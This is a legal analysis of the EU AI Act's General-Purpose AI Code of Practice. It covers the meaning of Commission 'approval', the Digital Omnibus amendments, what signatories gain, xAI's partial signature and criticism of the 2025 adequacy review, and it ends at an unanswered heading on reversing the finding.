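A law professor who co-chaired the drafting of the Copyright chapter also finds the assessment sufficient, based on a comparison with two older laws. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority first approves a code of conduct after judging its safeguards appropriate, and the Commission may then give the approved code general validity by implementing act. The Digital Services Act provides for an assessment of codes but no implementing act. On this view, the AI Act's adequacy assessment is equivalent to the GDPR's approval and gives a code its limited effect, while the implementing act was meant for a more far-reaching effect.

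The comparison with the GDPR is helpful but imperfect, because the AI Act uses the word "approve" at a different step. Under the GDPR, an authority approves the code and the Commission later gives it general validity. Under the original Article 56(6), the Commission did both in a single act. Legislators copying the GDPR's two steps would have written that the AI Office and the Board "approve" a code. The analogy makes it likely that they intended two levels of legal effect, but it can't explain why they put "approve" at the wrong level. The first sentence of Article 53(4) is a better argument for the assessment, since it doesn't depend on guessing which law the drafters used as a model.

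### What the Commission told providers

The Commission gave different answers at different times. In one of its FAQs on the Code, it wrote that if it approved the Code through an implementing act, the Code would obtain general validity and adherence would become a means of demonstrating compliance. Read literally, this meant that signing the Code had no legal effect until the committee had voted.

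According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), a news item from a British technology-law association, the condition when the final Code came out in July 2025 was that the Member States and the Commission "endorse" it. Neither subparagraph of Article 56(6) contained that word. The first clear statement came in the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, issued eight days after the Code, which said that providers could demonstrate compliance by adhering to a code that the AI Office and the Board had assessed as adequate. The Commission's FAQ on signing the Code gives the same condition and does not mention an implementing act.

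From then on, a signatory had little to fear from the Commission on this point, because the Commission enforces Chapter V and had said publicly that an assessment was enough. But the Commission's interpretation of a law does not bind the courts, so a judge could still have held that nobody had "approved" the Code.

### How the Digital Omnibus settled the question

The Digital Omnibus on AI removed one of the two candidates, the power to approve a code by implementing act, from Article 56(6). It also changed who assesses a code. According to Recital 41 in the Official Journal text, approval by implementing act is "not strictly necessary" because codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The recital adds that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate" under Article 56(6).

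Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, the wording that caused the problem, because the Omnibus amends nothing between Articles 50 and 56. A recital cannot change that wording. But an implementing act can no longer approve a code, so "approved" now either means "assessed as adequate" or describes nothing. Courts avoid interpretations that leave part of a law without effect. The second reading would do that, and it would also require every signatory to prove alternative means of compliance even though the Act invites it to use the code.

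This settles the matter only from 27 July 2026, when the Omnibus entered into force. Recital 41 is good evidence of what legislators intended in 2026, but weaker evidence of what the legislators of 2024 intended. The difference has little practical effect, because the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, six days after the amendment took effect.

#### The reference to Article 54(2)

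Recital 41 cites "Article 53(4) and Article 54(2)" as the basis for relying on a code, but the second reference is a mistake. Article 54(2) requires foreign providers to enable their EU representatives to carry out their tasks. The legislators evidently meant Article 55(2), the clause for models with systemic risk.

The error was already in the text of 18 June 2026 from the European Parliament and Council. It remained in the revised version on the Council's document register and in the version published in the Official Journal.

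The recital's wording is a weak basis for arguing that providers can rely on the Code for the duties in Article 53 but not for those in Article 55. Article 55(2) itself allows reliance, and the adequacy assessment that the recital mentions covers both articles. The institutions could correct the slip with a corrigendum, a formal correction in the Official Journal.

#### What went with general validity

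The Act does not define general validity, so it is hard to say what the Commission lost. The phrase comes from the GDPR, where a code approved by one national authority can be given general validity to extend it to the whole Union. The AI Code applied across the Union from the start, so it did not need extending.

The professor who co-chaired the Copyright chapter suggests that a code with general validity would have become the only way for any provider, signatory or not, to demonstrate compliance. That is difficult to reconcile with the last sentence of Article 53(4), under which providers that do not adhere to an approved code can use other means. A code that the Commission had approved by implementing act would have been an approved code on either reading of "approved", so Meta could still have refused it.

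The text better supports a more modest reading of the adequacy finding. The finding is an opinion, so national courts can disagree with it. An implementing act would have required them to accept the Code as a valid means of demonstrating compliance unless the Court of Justice declared the act invalid.

If this is right, the reasoning in recital 41 is slightly circular. The legislators removed the implementing act because codes have limited legal effect, but the implementing act was the only instrument that could have given a code more legal effect. Its removal makes little practical difference, because the Commission alone enforces Chapter V and can follow its own assessment of a code without a binding act.

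The Commission can no longer turn an adequate code into law, but the Omnibus left its other power over codes in place. Under Article 56(9), which euaiact.com's *Article 56* page reproduces, the Commission can still write binding common rules if a code is missing or inadequate.

### What a signatory gains

A provider that wants to show compliance has to establish that its methods would satisfy the duty if carried out properly, and that it did carry them out properly. The finding of adequacy mostly helps with the first.

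For example, a signatory that meets the Code's two-day deadline for reporting infrastructure failures does not have to argue that two days is fast enough. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission expects providers that don't sign it to report their measures and explain how these ensure compliance, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's.

The second benefit is lighter supervision. The Commission promises to focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Other providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models for evaluations throughout a model's life. The stated reason is that the AI Office will understand less about how they comply. That is a sensible reason to ask more questions at first, but it would become less convincing if the extra requests continued after a company had answered them all fully.

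These promises are in an FAQ and not in the Act, though they probably have some legal weight. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about competition fines, the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules on how it will act, and that departing from them can breach equal treatment or legitimate expectations. But an FAQ is less formal than the guidelines in that case, and a promise to "focus" on adherence still allows the Commission to consider other things.

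The European Commission also promised signatories more leniency in the first year. According to its general FAQ on the Code, if signatories do not fully implement every commitment immediately, the AI Office will treat them as acting in good faith and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". The FAQ on signing is more cautious, stating that the Office "will not necessarily" consider them to have broken their commitments. The stronger promise ended on 2 August 2026, and the Commission gave up little by making it because it could not yet impose fines.

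The Code can also affect the size of a fine. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. When the Commission sets the amount, it must take into account commitments that the provider made in a code of practice. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, implementing those commitments may count as a mitigating factor. However, the Act does not specify whether commitments should raise or lower a fine, and a provider that signed a commitment and then ignored it would be unlikely to receive a reduction.

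All of these benefits depend on staying a signatory, and a provider can withdraw at any time. The European Commission listed 26 signatories of the whole Code on 4 August 2025 and 21 by September 2026. Eight signatories, none of them large developers, had left the list, and three others had joined, including the German image-model company Black Forest Labs. The Commission's page does not explain the departures.

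### Reliance is not a presumption

A signatory does not get the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. The table compares the three ways of demonstrating compliance.

| | Harmonised standard | Code found adequate | Other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the methods good enough? | The law presumes so, for the duties the standard covers | The Commission has found so in general | The provider has to show it |
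| Did the provider follow them? | The provider has to show it | The provider has to show it | The provider has to show it |
| If the provider followed them, does it comply? | Yes, unless an authority proves otherwise | Probably, but the Commission can weigh all the evidence afresh | Depends on the Commission's assessment |
| Available for general-purpose models? | Not yet | Yes | Yes |

The difference between the first two columns matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. A provider relying on a standard then wins because the authority has not disproved the presumption, whereas one relying on the Code may not have demonstrated compliance. The difference would probably narrow if the Commission wanted to impose a fine, since it would then have to prove an infringement whichever route the provider had chosen.

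Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, a law firm briefing that predates the Opinion, concludes that the Code "does not provide legal certainty", because signing is voluntary and adherence is not conclusive evidence. The European Commission promises signatories "more legal certainty". Both are right, because the Commission is comparing the Code with other ways of proving compliance. The Code is clearly safer than a procedure a company designs itself, but it does not guarantee that the company will not be found in breach, and the Act currently offers no such guarantee for these models.

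The Omnibus shows how the legislators could have written a stronger finding. Under the new Article 50(7), the Commission assesses whether *adherence* to a code on labelling AI-generated content "is adequate to ensure compliance". The test in the new Article 56(6), the next point in the same amending law, is only whether codes "cover the obligations". A signatory of the General-Purpose AI Code therefore has a finding about the code's text, not about whether following it ensures compliance.

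The difference should not be exaggerated, because a code that covered the duties with ineffective measures would hardly be adequate. But the difference is consistent with the Commission's caution. CADE reports only that adherence "may serve as evidence" during oversight, and that participation does not replace wider duties, such as those under copyright law.

The finding does not make the Code enforceable. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act, but not for breaking a promise in the Code. If a signatory misses a deadline that only the Code contains, it can no longer cite the Code as evidence that it complies with the Act on that point, and it can expect questions from the Commission.

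### A signatory that did everything in the Code

A signatory might, for example, have a new model that is very good at finding flaws in software. In its Framework, the company has decided that the cyber risk is acceptable if a filter blocks at least 95% of attempts to obtain working attack code. In tests, the filter blocks 97%. The company brings in external evaluators, sends the AI Office its Model Report on time and releases the model.

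Four months later the AI Office runs its own evaluation and gets the same result, 97 out of 100, but draws a different conclusion. It considers the mitigation insufficient under Article 55(1)(b) because a criminal gang can send the model 10,000 requests in an afternoon. If 3 per cent succeed, the gang has about 300 pieces of working attack code.

The AI Office would probably argue first that the company had not followed the Code. Commitment 5 requires "appropriate" mitigations, and the Office can say that a filter with this failure rate is not appropriate for this model. Because so many of the Code's terms are open, the Office can present many disagreements about the law as disagreements about adherence, which makes a promise to focus on adherence less valuable.

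Even if the company wins that argument, it still has to satisfy the Act, and the Opinion is fairly weak evidence that it does. The Commission examined the Code's text before this model existed and did not assess the filter or the figure of 95, which the company chose itself. The Office's test results, by contrast, are about the actual model. If a harmonised standard had set the figure at 95, the law would have presumed that the company complied, and the Commission would have had to prove that meeting the standard was not enough.

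What happens next depends on what the Commission wants:

- **A better filter.** The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company under Article 93. If the company offers to improve the filter, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. If it does not, the Commission can require mitigation measures, provided the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. Having followed the Code is no defence to such a request.
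- **A fine for the past four months.** Under Article 101 the Commission must find that the company broke the Act intentionally or negligently. That would be hard to show against a company that had followed, in full, a code the Commission itself had found adequate, especially if its Model Report had disclosed the figure of 95 and nobody at the AI Office had objected.

The finding therefore protects a careful signatory much better against punishment for what it has done than against demands to do more. The protection against fines is not absolute. In *Schenker* (2013), another competition case, the Court of Justice held that relying on a lawyer's advice or a national authority's decision did not exempt a company from a fine. But the company in this example would be relying on the Commission, the same body that wanted to fine it. If the company ignored a formal request to improve the filter,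 the Commission could fine it for that alone, and the Code would be little help.

The company could challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel or reduce it. The courts would probably dismiss a direct challenge to the Opinion without considering its merits, because the EU treaties do not allow a party to seek the annulment of an opinion unless it has binding effects in substance.

### xAI and the single chapter

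xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and the European Commission was already listing it separately three days after the Opinion. Its position is therefore different for each group of duties:

| Duties | How xAI demonstrates compliance |
|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a) and (b): documentation | Its own means, for assessment by the Commission |
| Article 53(1)(c): copyright policy | Its own means, for assessment by the Commission |
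| Article 53(1)(d): summary of training content | The AI Office's template, like every other provider |
| Article 55(1)(a) to (d): systemic risk | The Code |

The Act does not clearly allow this. Article 56(7) lets a provider whose models present *no* systemic risk limit its adherence to the duties in Article 53, unless it wants to join "the full code". xAI did the reverse. One could infer that partial adherence is an exception for smaller providers, and that a provider of models with systemic risk must accept the whole code or none of it.

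The better view is that xAI's choice is valid, because Articles 53(4) and 55(2) are separate permissions. The first lets providers rely on a code for the duties in Article 53, the second for those in Article 55, and neither depends on the other. The Commission's rule is also simple and fair. Under its FAQ on signing, a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits "in that respect", so xAI's commitments on cyberattacks give it no benefit on copyright.

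According to the FAQ, even a provider with no systemic-risk model may voluntarily sign the Safety and Security chapter, as long as it specifies which models it will apply the measures to.

#### One code or three?

If providers can choose between the chapters, the Commission may have assessed three codes rather than one, and the text supports both readings. The Commission describes "three separately authored chapters", and the chairs of the Safety and Security chapter, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, present that chapter as a way to comply with "one subset" of the duties. But all three chapters share the same objectives and refer to "this Code", the signature form covers a single document, and the Commission gave one Opinion with one conclusion.

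Formally, then, there is one code. This matters because xAI is using a finding about the whole Code to support relying on one part of it. That is justified only if each chapter covers its own duties without depending on the others. The Commission matched duties to particular chapters, and the Safety and Security chapter is nearly self-contained on systemic risk. A finding that the Code covers Articles 53 and 55 therefore includes a finding that this chapter covers Article 55.

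The opposite choice, signing only the Transparency chapter, would be less secure for a provider of a model with systemic risk. The chapter's form has no entry for evaluation results, so the provider could follow the chapter fully and still have incomplete documentation, even though the Commission had found the Code as a whole adequate for Article 53.

xAI has the opposite advantage. The evaluation results in its Model Reports also belong in its technical documentation, so its signature on one chapter gives it part of the material it needs to show compliance with a duty outside that chapter.

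A court may never have to decide whether there is one code or three, because selective signing suits the companies that use it and the Commission accepts it. The issue would become urgent if somebody found a serious defect in one chapter. If the Copyright chapter did not cover Article 53(1)(c), a single code would no longer cover all the duties in Articles 53 and 55. A strict reader could then argue that xAI had lost its approved code because of a chapter it never signed. Treating each chapter as separate for purposes of reliance avoids that result, and it is the only approach consistent with letting xAI sign one chapter.

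## Was the review rushed or too deferential?

The cha​rge that the review was too deferential is stronger than the charge that it was rushed, mainly because the Commission had helped to produce the Code it then judged. The review was short, but the Commission's staff already knew the text well. Most of the published criticism, though, concerns the drafting of the Code rather than the assessment of 1 August 2025.

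### From the call to the finding

The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force. At the same time, it opened a public consultation, which drew 427 submissions. It held the first plenary on 30 September with nearly 1,000 people. Digital Policy Alert lists the dates of the later drafts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office calls for participants |
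| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | The legal deadline for a code passes |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final Code |
| 18 July 2025 | The Commission publishes its guidelines on general-purpose models |
| 24 July 2025 | The AI Office publishes the training-content template |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission and the Board find the Code adequate |
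| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply |

If the Code had been ready on 2 May, the two assessors would have had 91 days before 1 August. It was 69 days late, which left them 22 days. Sixteen of those were weekdays, including Belgium's national holiday. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) attributes the delay to several stakeholders who pushed back against the Code.

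Soder and Prović wrote on 17 July, before the finding, that OpenAI and Mistral had already signed. According to another account, providers had only indicated that they were willing to sign at this stage. The signature form also let a company opt out within a set period, so signing early was not much of a commitment. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) described the text as "presented as final", subject to assessment and approval. The companies that signed early evidently thought a positive finding was likely before either assessor had given one.

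The duties would have begun on 2 August even without a finished code. Every provider would then have had to persuade the Commission that its own methods were adequate, and the Commission could have started work on binding common rules. Failure to finish the code would also have helped the companies that, as Gil Gasiola reported in mid-July, were pressing for a two-year pause in enforcement. The Commission refused to delay the Act, according to Digital Watch's *EU confirms AI Act rollout and releases GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), and refusing would have been awkward without a code to offer.

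The law did not require the assessors to finish by 2 August. Article 56(9) sets that date for finalising a code, which the experts had done on 10 July, and Article 56(6) sets no deadline for assessing it. If the Commission had taken until 1 October, signatories would have spent two months following an unapproved code, and a strict reader of the law could have asked them to prove compliance in some other way. But the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026 and had promised signatories leniency for the first year, so the harm from the delay would have been mostly political.

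### Was three weeks enough?

One argument that the review was rushed is that the text had changed so much since the third draft that anyone who had studied that draft in March had to do much of the work again in July. The third draft had 18 commitments, 16 of them for models with systemic risk, while the final Code has 12, 10 of them for those models.

A small team of lawyers could probably match twelve commitments with eight duties and two annexes in three weeks. But the Commission had hardly enough time for other steps a careful assessor might want to take, such as asking a few providers to try out the Model Documentation Form, or inviting comments on the final wording and considering the replies. It also had little time to send a faulty measure back to the drafters.

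The law professor who co-chaired the drafting of the Copyright chapter argues that the text of 10 July already reflected the positions and red lines of all the key actors (the chairs, the providers, the Commission and the newly formed Board). Otherwise, he says, the signing and approval could not have been completed within three weeks. In the same passage, he writes that the Commission and the Board "rubber-stamped" the outcome.

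This is a fairly good reply to the charge that the Commission rushed. The AI Office had worked with the chairs throughout the drafting and given them legal advice. Its staff did not need 22 days to learn what the Code contained, and they had presumably raised their legal doubts before July.

If the Commission had settled its objections during the drafting, the Opinion was not an independent check of the Code, because it confirmed a bargain to which the Commission was already a party. A text can also respect everybody's red lines and still fall short of the Act, because a red line marks what an actor will refuse to accept, not what the law requires. The exemption for missing energy data may be an example.

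The argument is also partly circular. The professor infers from the speed of the approval that the actors had already agreed, then uses that agreement to explain the speed. A Commission determined to approve a code before 2 August, whatever the code's faults, would have acted just as quickly.

He helped to write the Code, so he has some interest in presenting the drafting as the stage that mattered. But his account gains some credibility because he was there and because "rubber-stamped" is an unflattering word for the approval of his own chapter. He cannot give much detail, because all the chairs signed a declaration that bars them from disclosing how the drafting went until 10 July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees in writing.

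#### The Board's late start

The professor's explanation fits the Board much less well. The Board and its steering group on general-purpose models took shape only in late 2024, after the AI Office had designed and begun the process. According to the same account, the Board mostly advised on the drafting or even just observed it, and the Member States could not keep up with the AI Office's pace. National authorities had no influence, probably because none was operating yet.

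The idea of using codes for these models seems to go back to France, Germany and Italy, which circulated a paper in November 2023 that opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Less than two years later, the 27 EU governments, including these three, had 22 days to assess the finished Code. Their representatives knew the third draft, but the text had since been substantially rewritten, so they had to judge it from scratch unless they had seen later versions in private.

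The charge of haste is reasonable against the Board but weak against the Commission. This matters because the Board, unlike the Commission, had not helped run the drafting. A slow, sceptical reading by the Member States on the Board would therefore have been worth more than a second reading by the Commission's AI Office.

#### What more time would have changed

More time to read would probably not have changed the finding. Sergey Lagodinsky, the Member of the European Parliament who objected to the energy exemption, found the problem and made it public within 19 days, and the Commission approved the Code anyway.

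The delay removed the chance to correct the text. If the experts had delivered the Code in early May, the Commission could have told them that one sentence in the form contradicted Annex XI, and they could have deleted it by June. By the end of July, the Commission had to either accept the Code with that sentence or reopen a text that companies had begun to sign, days before the duties were due to start. Because the late delivery made it difficult to give any answer other than "adequate", the charge of haste is hard to separate from the charge of deference.

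### Deference to providers

The fullest account of industry influence is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl. Both organisations campaign against corporate lobbying. They drew on lobby papers and interviews with insiders, and published in April 2025, between the third draft and the final text.

Their main finding was that model providers had more access than other participants. The working-group chairs held dedicated workshops for providers, and 15 of the invited companies, nearly half, were American. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops and, according to the investigators' sources, never received the minutes. In the general meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. During the meetings,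 participants could not unmute themselves or write comments and could react only with emojis. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. A participant from the free-expression organisation Article 19 recalled being told there that only minor changes were still possible.

Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Those stakeholders did include more organisations, but that is a poor measure of influence when developers can talk to the drafters and the others mostly listen.

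The investigators also show that the drafts changed in the direction companies wanted. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk, and in the third draft it did. The drafters also softened, and later dropped, a duty to check the copyright status of third-party datasets. This is good evidence that the companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that they caused the changes. The chairs had their own legal reason for making discrimination optional, since they read the Act's definition of systemic risk as limited to dangers specific to the most advanced models.

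Other critics made similar complaints. In March 2025 a group of MEPs wrote about the drafts to Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible. According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they saw a "dangerous, undemocratic move" to use a code to narrow a law that Parliament and the governments had agreed. Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared the Commission was yielding to lobbying by US companies and pressure from the Trump administration. Euronews (2025) reported that the US Mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. At the end of June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access in the last stage, including to the latest text.

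The Commission also faced criticism over three outside organisations it had hired to support the drafting: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, that Accenture, a partner of several model providers, had bought Intellera, and that the Centre had all the large technology companies as paying members. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups had prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest. An expert on public management told the investigators that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they may be problematic politically. The contractors mainly organised meetings and handled communications, but sources said that they also reviewed or summarised written comments.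 Because there were hundreds of submissions, whoever summarised them may have had some influence over what the drafters noticed.

#### The defence of the providers' role

Article 56(3) gives providers a better position than other private participants. It lets the AI Office invite providers to "participate in the drawing-up" of codes, while civil society, academia and others "may support the process". Providers are also the only organisations that can sign the Code, and they know most about how their models work. The chairs were free to meet anyone else who asked. A code that no major developer would sign would have been useless, and the critics knew this. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory, "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke."

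The defence justifies the workshops, I think most readers would agree, better than it justifies withholding the minutes.

Article 56(3) gives providers a larger part in drafting, but it does not justify withholding what providers said from other participants. The same sentence gives national authorities equal standing with providers, yet those authorities were absent.

By July the lead MEPs were more positive, saying that the AI Office and the drafters had delivered a compromise that kept the core protections despite "intense lobbying, time pressure, and geopolitical tensions". The co-chairs of Parliament's working group on the Act also welcomed the final Code. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025), they added that its effectiveness would depend on enforcement and urged everyone involved to resist attempts to dilute it.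 This support matters because some of the harshest criticism in March had come from Parliament, though it applies to the text and not to the way the Commission assessed it.

None of this evidence shows that providers influenced the assessment itself. The Opinion did not challenge the energy exemption, which suits providers, but it also did not challenge the external evaluations or the publication of safety summaries, which industry had resisted or which go beyond the Act. That looks more like deference to a finished text than to the companies about to sign it.

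### Deference to the drafters

Companies or their associations usually write codes of conduct under the EU's data protection and online platform laws. The AI Office instead appointed 13 independent experts to write this Code, and did not pay them. Most had a background in computer science or AI governance, and only those responsible for the copyright rules were lawyers. More than half worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge and universities in Montréal and Ottawa.

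Bryson (2025), in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, records a concern that "regulatory amateurs", many with present or past ties to companies hostile to EU digital rules, were bypassing the EU's legitimate procedures. The Act lends some support to this concern. Article 56(3) mentions independent experts only among those who "may support the process" and does not provide for them to write the code.

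Defenders of the process think its independent authors were its best feature. Soder and Prović point out that traditional standards bodies allow limited public input and can exclude smaller organisations through participation fees. They think experts who mediate between many interests could be more accessible and legitimate, although they warn of tokenism. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some civil society groups accused the drafters and the AI Office of favouring US companies, while others praised the inclusiveness but said the pace and the need for technical knowledge were barriers to taking part.

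If the drafting was meant to be independent, the Commission had a good reason not to rewrite the experts' choices. The choice between giving a signatory 14 days or 20 to answer a downstream company is a matter of judgement, and an assessor who overruled the drafters on such things would have made the Code its own. But Article 56(6) requires the assessors to judge whether the measures meet the Act, and a text written mostly by people who are not lawyers needs that legal check more than most.

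The evidence on whether the Commission was too deferential is mixed. It openly noted the Code's lack of performance indicators, so it was willing to criticize the text. But it told Lagodinsky that it could only decide on the Code as a whole, which in effect gave the drafters the final say on any provision that was not bad enough to justify rejecting the entire Code.

### The Commission as judge of its own work

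The AI Office wrote the consultation questions, designed the drafting rounds and selected the chairs. It worked constantly with the chairs to keep the text consistent and gave them legal advice, sometimes with the Commission's copyright unit. It also added an information box to the second draft, in which it suggested that some of the material on systemic risk might fit better in Commission guidelines. The Commission, which includes the Office, then assessed the finished code.

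An official who has advised a drafter that a clause is lawful will seldom conclude a few weeks later that it is not. Even an official acting in good faith will have the same reasons in mind both times, so a mistake in the advice is likely to reappear in the assessment. The Commission also had an institutional interest in finding the code adequate, because otherwise the AI Office's first large project would have failed after a year, and the Commission might have had to write the rules itself.

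The best defence is that the legislators, not the Commission, decided in Article 56 that the AI Office would both help draw up the code and assess it. The co-chair of the Copyright chapter also writes that the drafters did not always write in a way that the Commission embraced. If so, the Commission was partly judging other people's decisions. The Commission also has to enforce Chapter V, which gives it a reason to want a code that works.

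The same overlap is milder under the GDPR, where a data protection authority may discuss a draft code with an industry association before approving it but does not choose the code's authors or run their meetings. The AI Act goes further, but adds a second assessor, the Board, as a safeguard. That safeguard was weak in 2025 because the Board started late, relied on the AI Office as its secretariat and published its assessment on the same day as the Commission.

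Giving reasons would have been the other safeguard. An assessor with a stake in the outcome can still be convincing if it sets out and answers the best objections, because readers can then judge the answers. The Commission's reported reasoning on indicators partly does this. Its reported reasoning on energy does not answer a precise legal objection that someone had publicly put to it.

### Criticism of the review itself

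Almost everything above about providers and drafters predates the final Code. Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation, the MEPs' letter, the complaint about the contractors and the article by Nemitz and Oueslati all date from between March and June 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the European Writers' Council complaining of a "rushed procedure", but that complaint was about the deadlines for commenting on drafts. The July objections from rights holders and Meta were about the Code's content.

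Two criticisms concern the assessment itself. The professor's remark about rubber-stamping takes up a sentence or two in an article mainly about how codes of practice work. Only Lagodinsky's complaint led to an official inquiry. The inquiry's title in the European Ombudsman's *What's new* (2026) refers to how the Commission "assessed" the energy provisions, so the Ombudsman was examining the review as well as the Code. According to the Ombudsman's announcement, she asked for a first meeting by 20 March 2026 and for the reasoning the Commission would apply in deciding whether to approve the Code by implementing act. But the inquiry dealt mainly with one exemption, and did not examine whether 22 days were enough or whether the AI Office should have assessed a text it had helped develop.

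There is therefore little direct evidence against the review. No public evidence shows that officials ignored internal warnings or that a provider intervened between 10 July and 1 August. The charge of self-review rests on the well-documented structure of the process and on an inference about how people behave in such a structure. That inference is plausible, but one contested entry in a form is a weak test of it.

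### Had anything improved by July 2026?

The second code under the Act, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, can be compared with the first. The AI Office opened the call for participants on 4 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary code of practice* reports that six independent experts drew up the text, and Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) says there were two drafts before the final version.

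| | General-purpose AI models | AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | 10 June 2026 |
| Commission's assessment | 1 August 2025, after 22 days | 8 July 2026, after 28 days |
| Board's assessment | 1 August 2025, after 22 days | 9 July 2026, after 29 days |
| Commission guidelines | 18 July 2025, before the assessments | 20 July 2026, after the assessments |
| First duties apply | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |

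The timing was better than in 2025. The assessors had about a week more to review a shorter list of duties, and companies had 24 days between the second finding and the first duties, compared with one day in 2025. For generative systems already on the market, the duty to mark content in machine-readable form starts only on 2 December 2026 (Reed Smith, 2026). A negative finding in July 2026 would have been embarrassing, but it would have left some time to correct the text.

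The order of events improved less. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) notes that the code was open for signature while the Commission and the Board were still assessing it, as in 2025. The Commission again went first and the Board followed a day later. The sequence was worse in one respect, because the Commission found the code adequate 12 days before it published the final guidelines. Reed Smith describes the guidelines as clarifying what the obligations require and the code as showing how to implement them, so it would be natural to settle the guidelines before judging the code. A draft of the guidelines was available, and Reed Smith considers the changes an evolution, so the practical harm was probably small.

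It is harder to tell whether the reasoning improved. The conclusion Reed Smith quotes is bolder than the 2025 one because it calls the code "adequate to ensure compliance", although it keeps the warning that adherence is not conclusive evidence. The briefing does not mention any weaknesses the Commission identified, whereas in 2025 the Commission at least named the missing indicators. European Outdoor Group's *EC unveils final Code of Practice on AI-generated content* reports that the Board noted eight commitments covering both the providers of AI systems and the companies that use them. This describes the code's contents but gives no reason to think the code is sufficient.

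The roles also still overlapped. Morais Leitão (2026) describes the same arrangement as before, in which independent experts drafted the code, the AI Office facilitated the process, and the Commission then issued an Opinion. The Board was in a stronger position this time because it had existed throughout the drafting and the Member States had commented on the drafts. Governments also had a more direct reason to read the code closely than in the summer of 2025, because their own market surveillance authorities can investigate companies under the labelling rules.

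## Can the finding lapse or be withdrawn?

The finding of August 2025 has no expiry date, and the AI Act has no procedure for withdrawing it. The Commission can probably still reverse the finding, because Article 56(6) lets it assess a code and doesn't limit it to one assessment. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public reassessment of the Code and no published monitoring report.

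### What monitoring can measure

Article 56(6) also requires the Commission and the Board to "regularly monitor and evaluate" whether participants achieve a code's objectives. It does not specify how often, or require anyone to publish the results. In the text from the European Parliament and Council, the duty to publish covers only the "assessment of the adequacy" of a code. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reproduces the original paragraph, which had the same gap. The Commission could therefore be monitoring the Code diligently without the public knowing.

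In 2025 the assessors compared the Code's text with the Act's. Monitoring covers how companies apply the Code, which nobody could observe before the duties applied. It can show, for example, whether the AI Office can judge a model's risks from the reports that signatories send. It is much less suited to measuring progress towards the Code's overarching objective, which in the Future of Life Institute's edition includes "a high level of protection of health, safety, and fundamental rights", because nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without the Code. The Code also has no performance indicators, so the Commission has to choose its own measures.

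Even simple counts need interpretation. Signatories might learn of 40 serious incidents in a year and report 30 on time. If the ten late reports all came from one company, that company has a compliance problem. If they came from eight companies that had each misunderstood what counts as a serious incident, the fault is more likely in the Code.

A bad result would have no automatic consequence. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission and that law's board can invite signatories to take "the necessary action" if they systematically fail to follow a code of conduct. Article 56 contains no similar provision. A code could also cover every duty in Articles 53 and 55 and still fail to achieve its objectives, for instance because most signatories ignored it.

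### The plans for review

Digital Policy Alert reports that the Commission described the Code in its Opinion as subject to future monitoring, evaluation and "potential adaptation". CADE also says in its summary that the finding does not preclude a reassessment, though this may be CADE's own wording.

The European Commission's general FAQ on the Code says the AI Office will review it at least once every two years, but does not promise a revision. The Office may also help to update the Code formally if the technology or the risks change, or if experience with the Act shows a need. Article 56(8) of the Act also leaves room for discretion, requiring the Office to encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes "as appropriate".

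If the two years run from publication, the first review is due by 10 July 2027. That would help providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, because those models must comply with the Act from 2 August 2027 and the providers will want to know which version of the Code to follow.

AI can change a lot in two years, and the first Code took nearly a year to draft. The FAQ mentions a possible "streamlined process" for updates but does not describe one. In an emergency, the Commission could act fastest by issuing guidance on how an existing measure applies to a new danger. But guidance cannot add a measure to the Code, and a signatory could reasonably object if the AI Office tried to use it that way.

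### Could the Commission reverse its finding?

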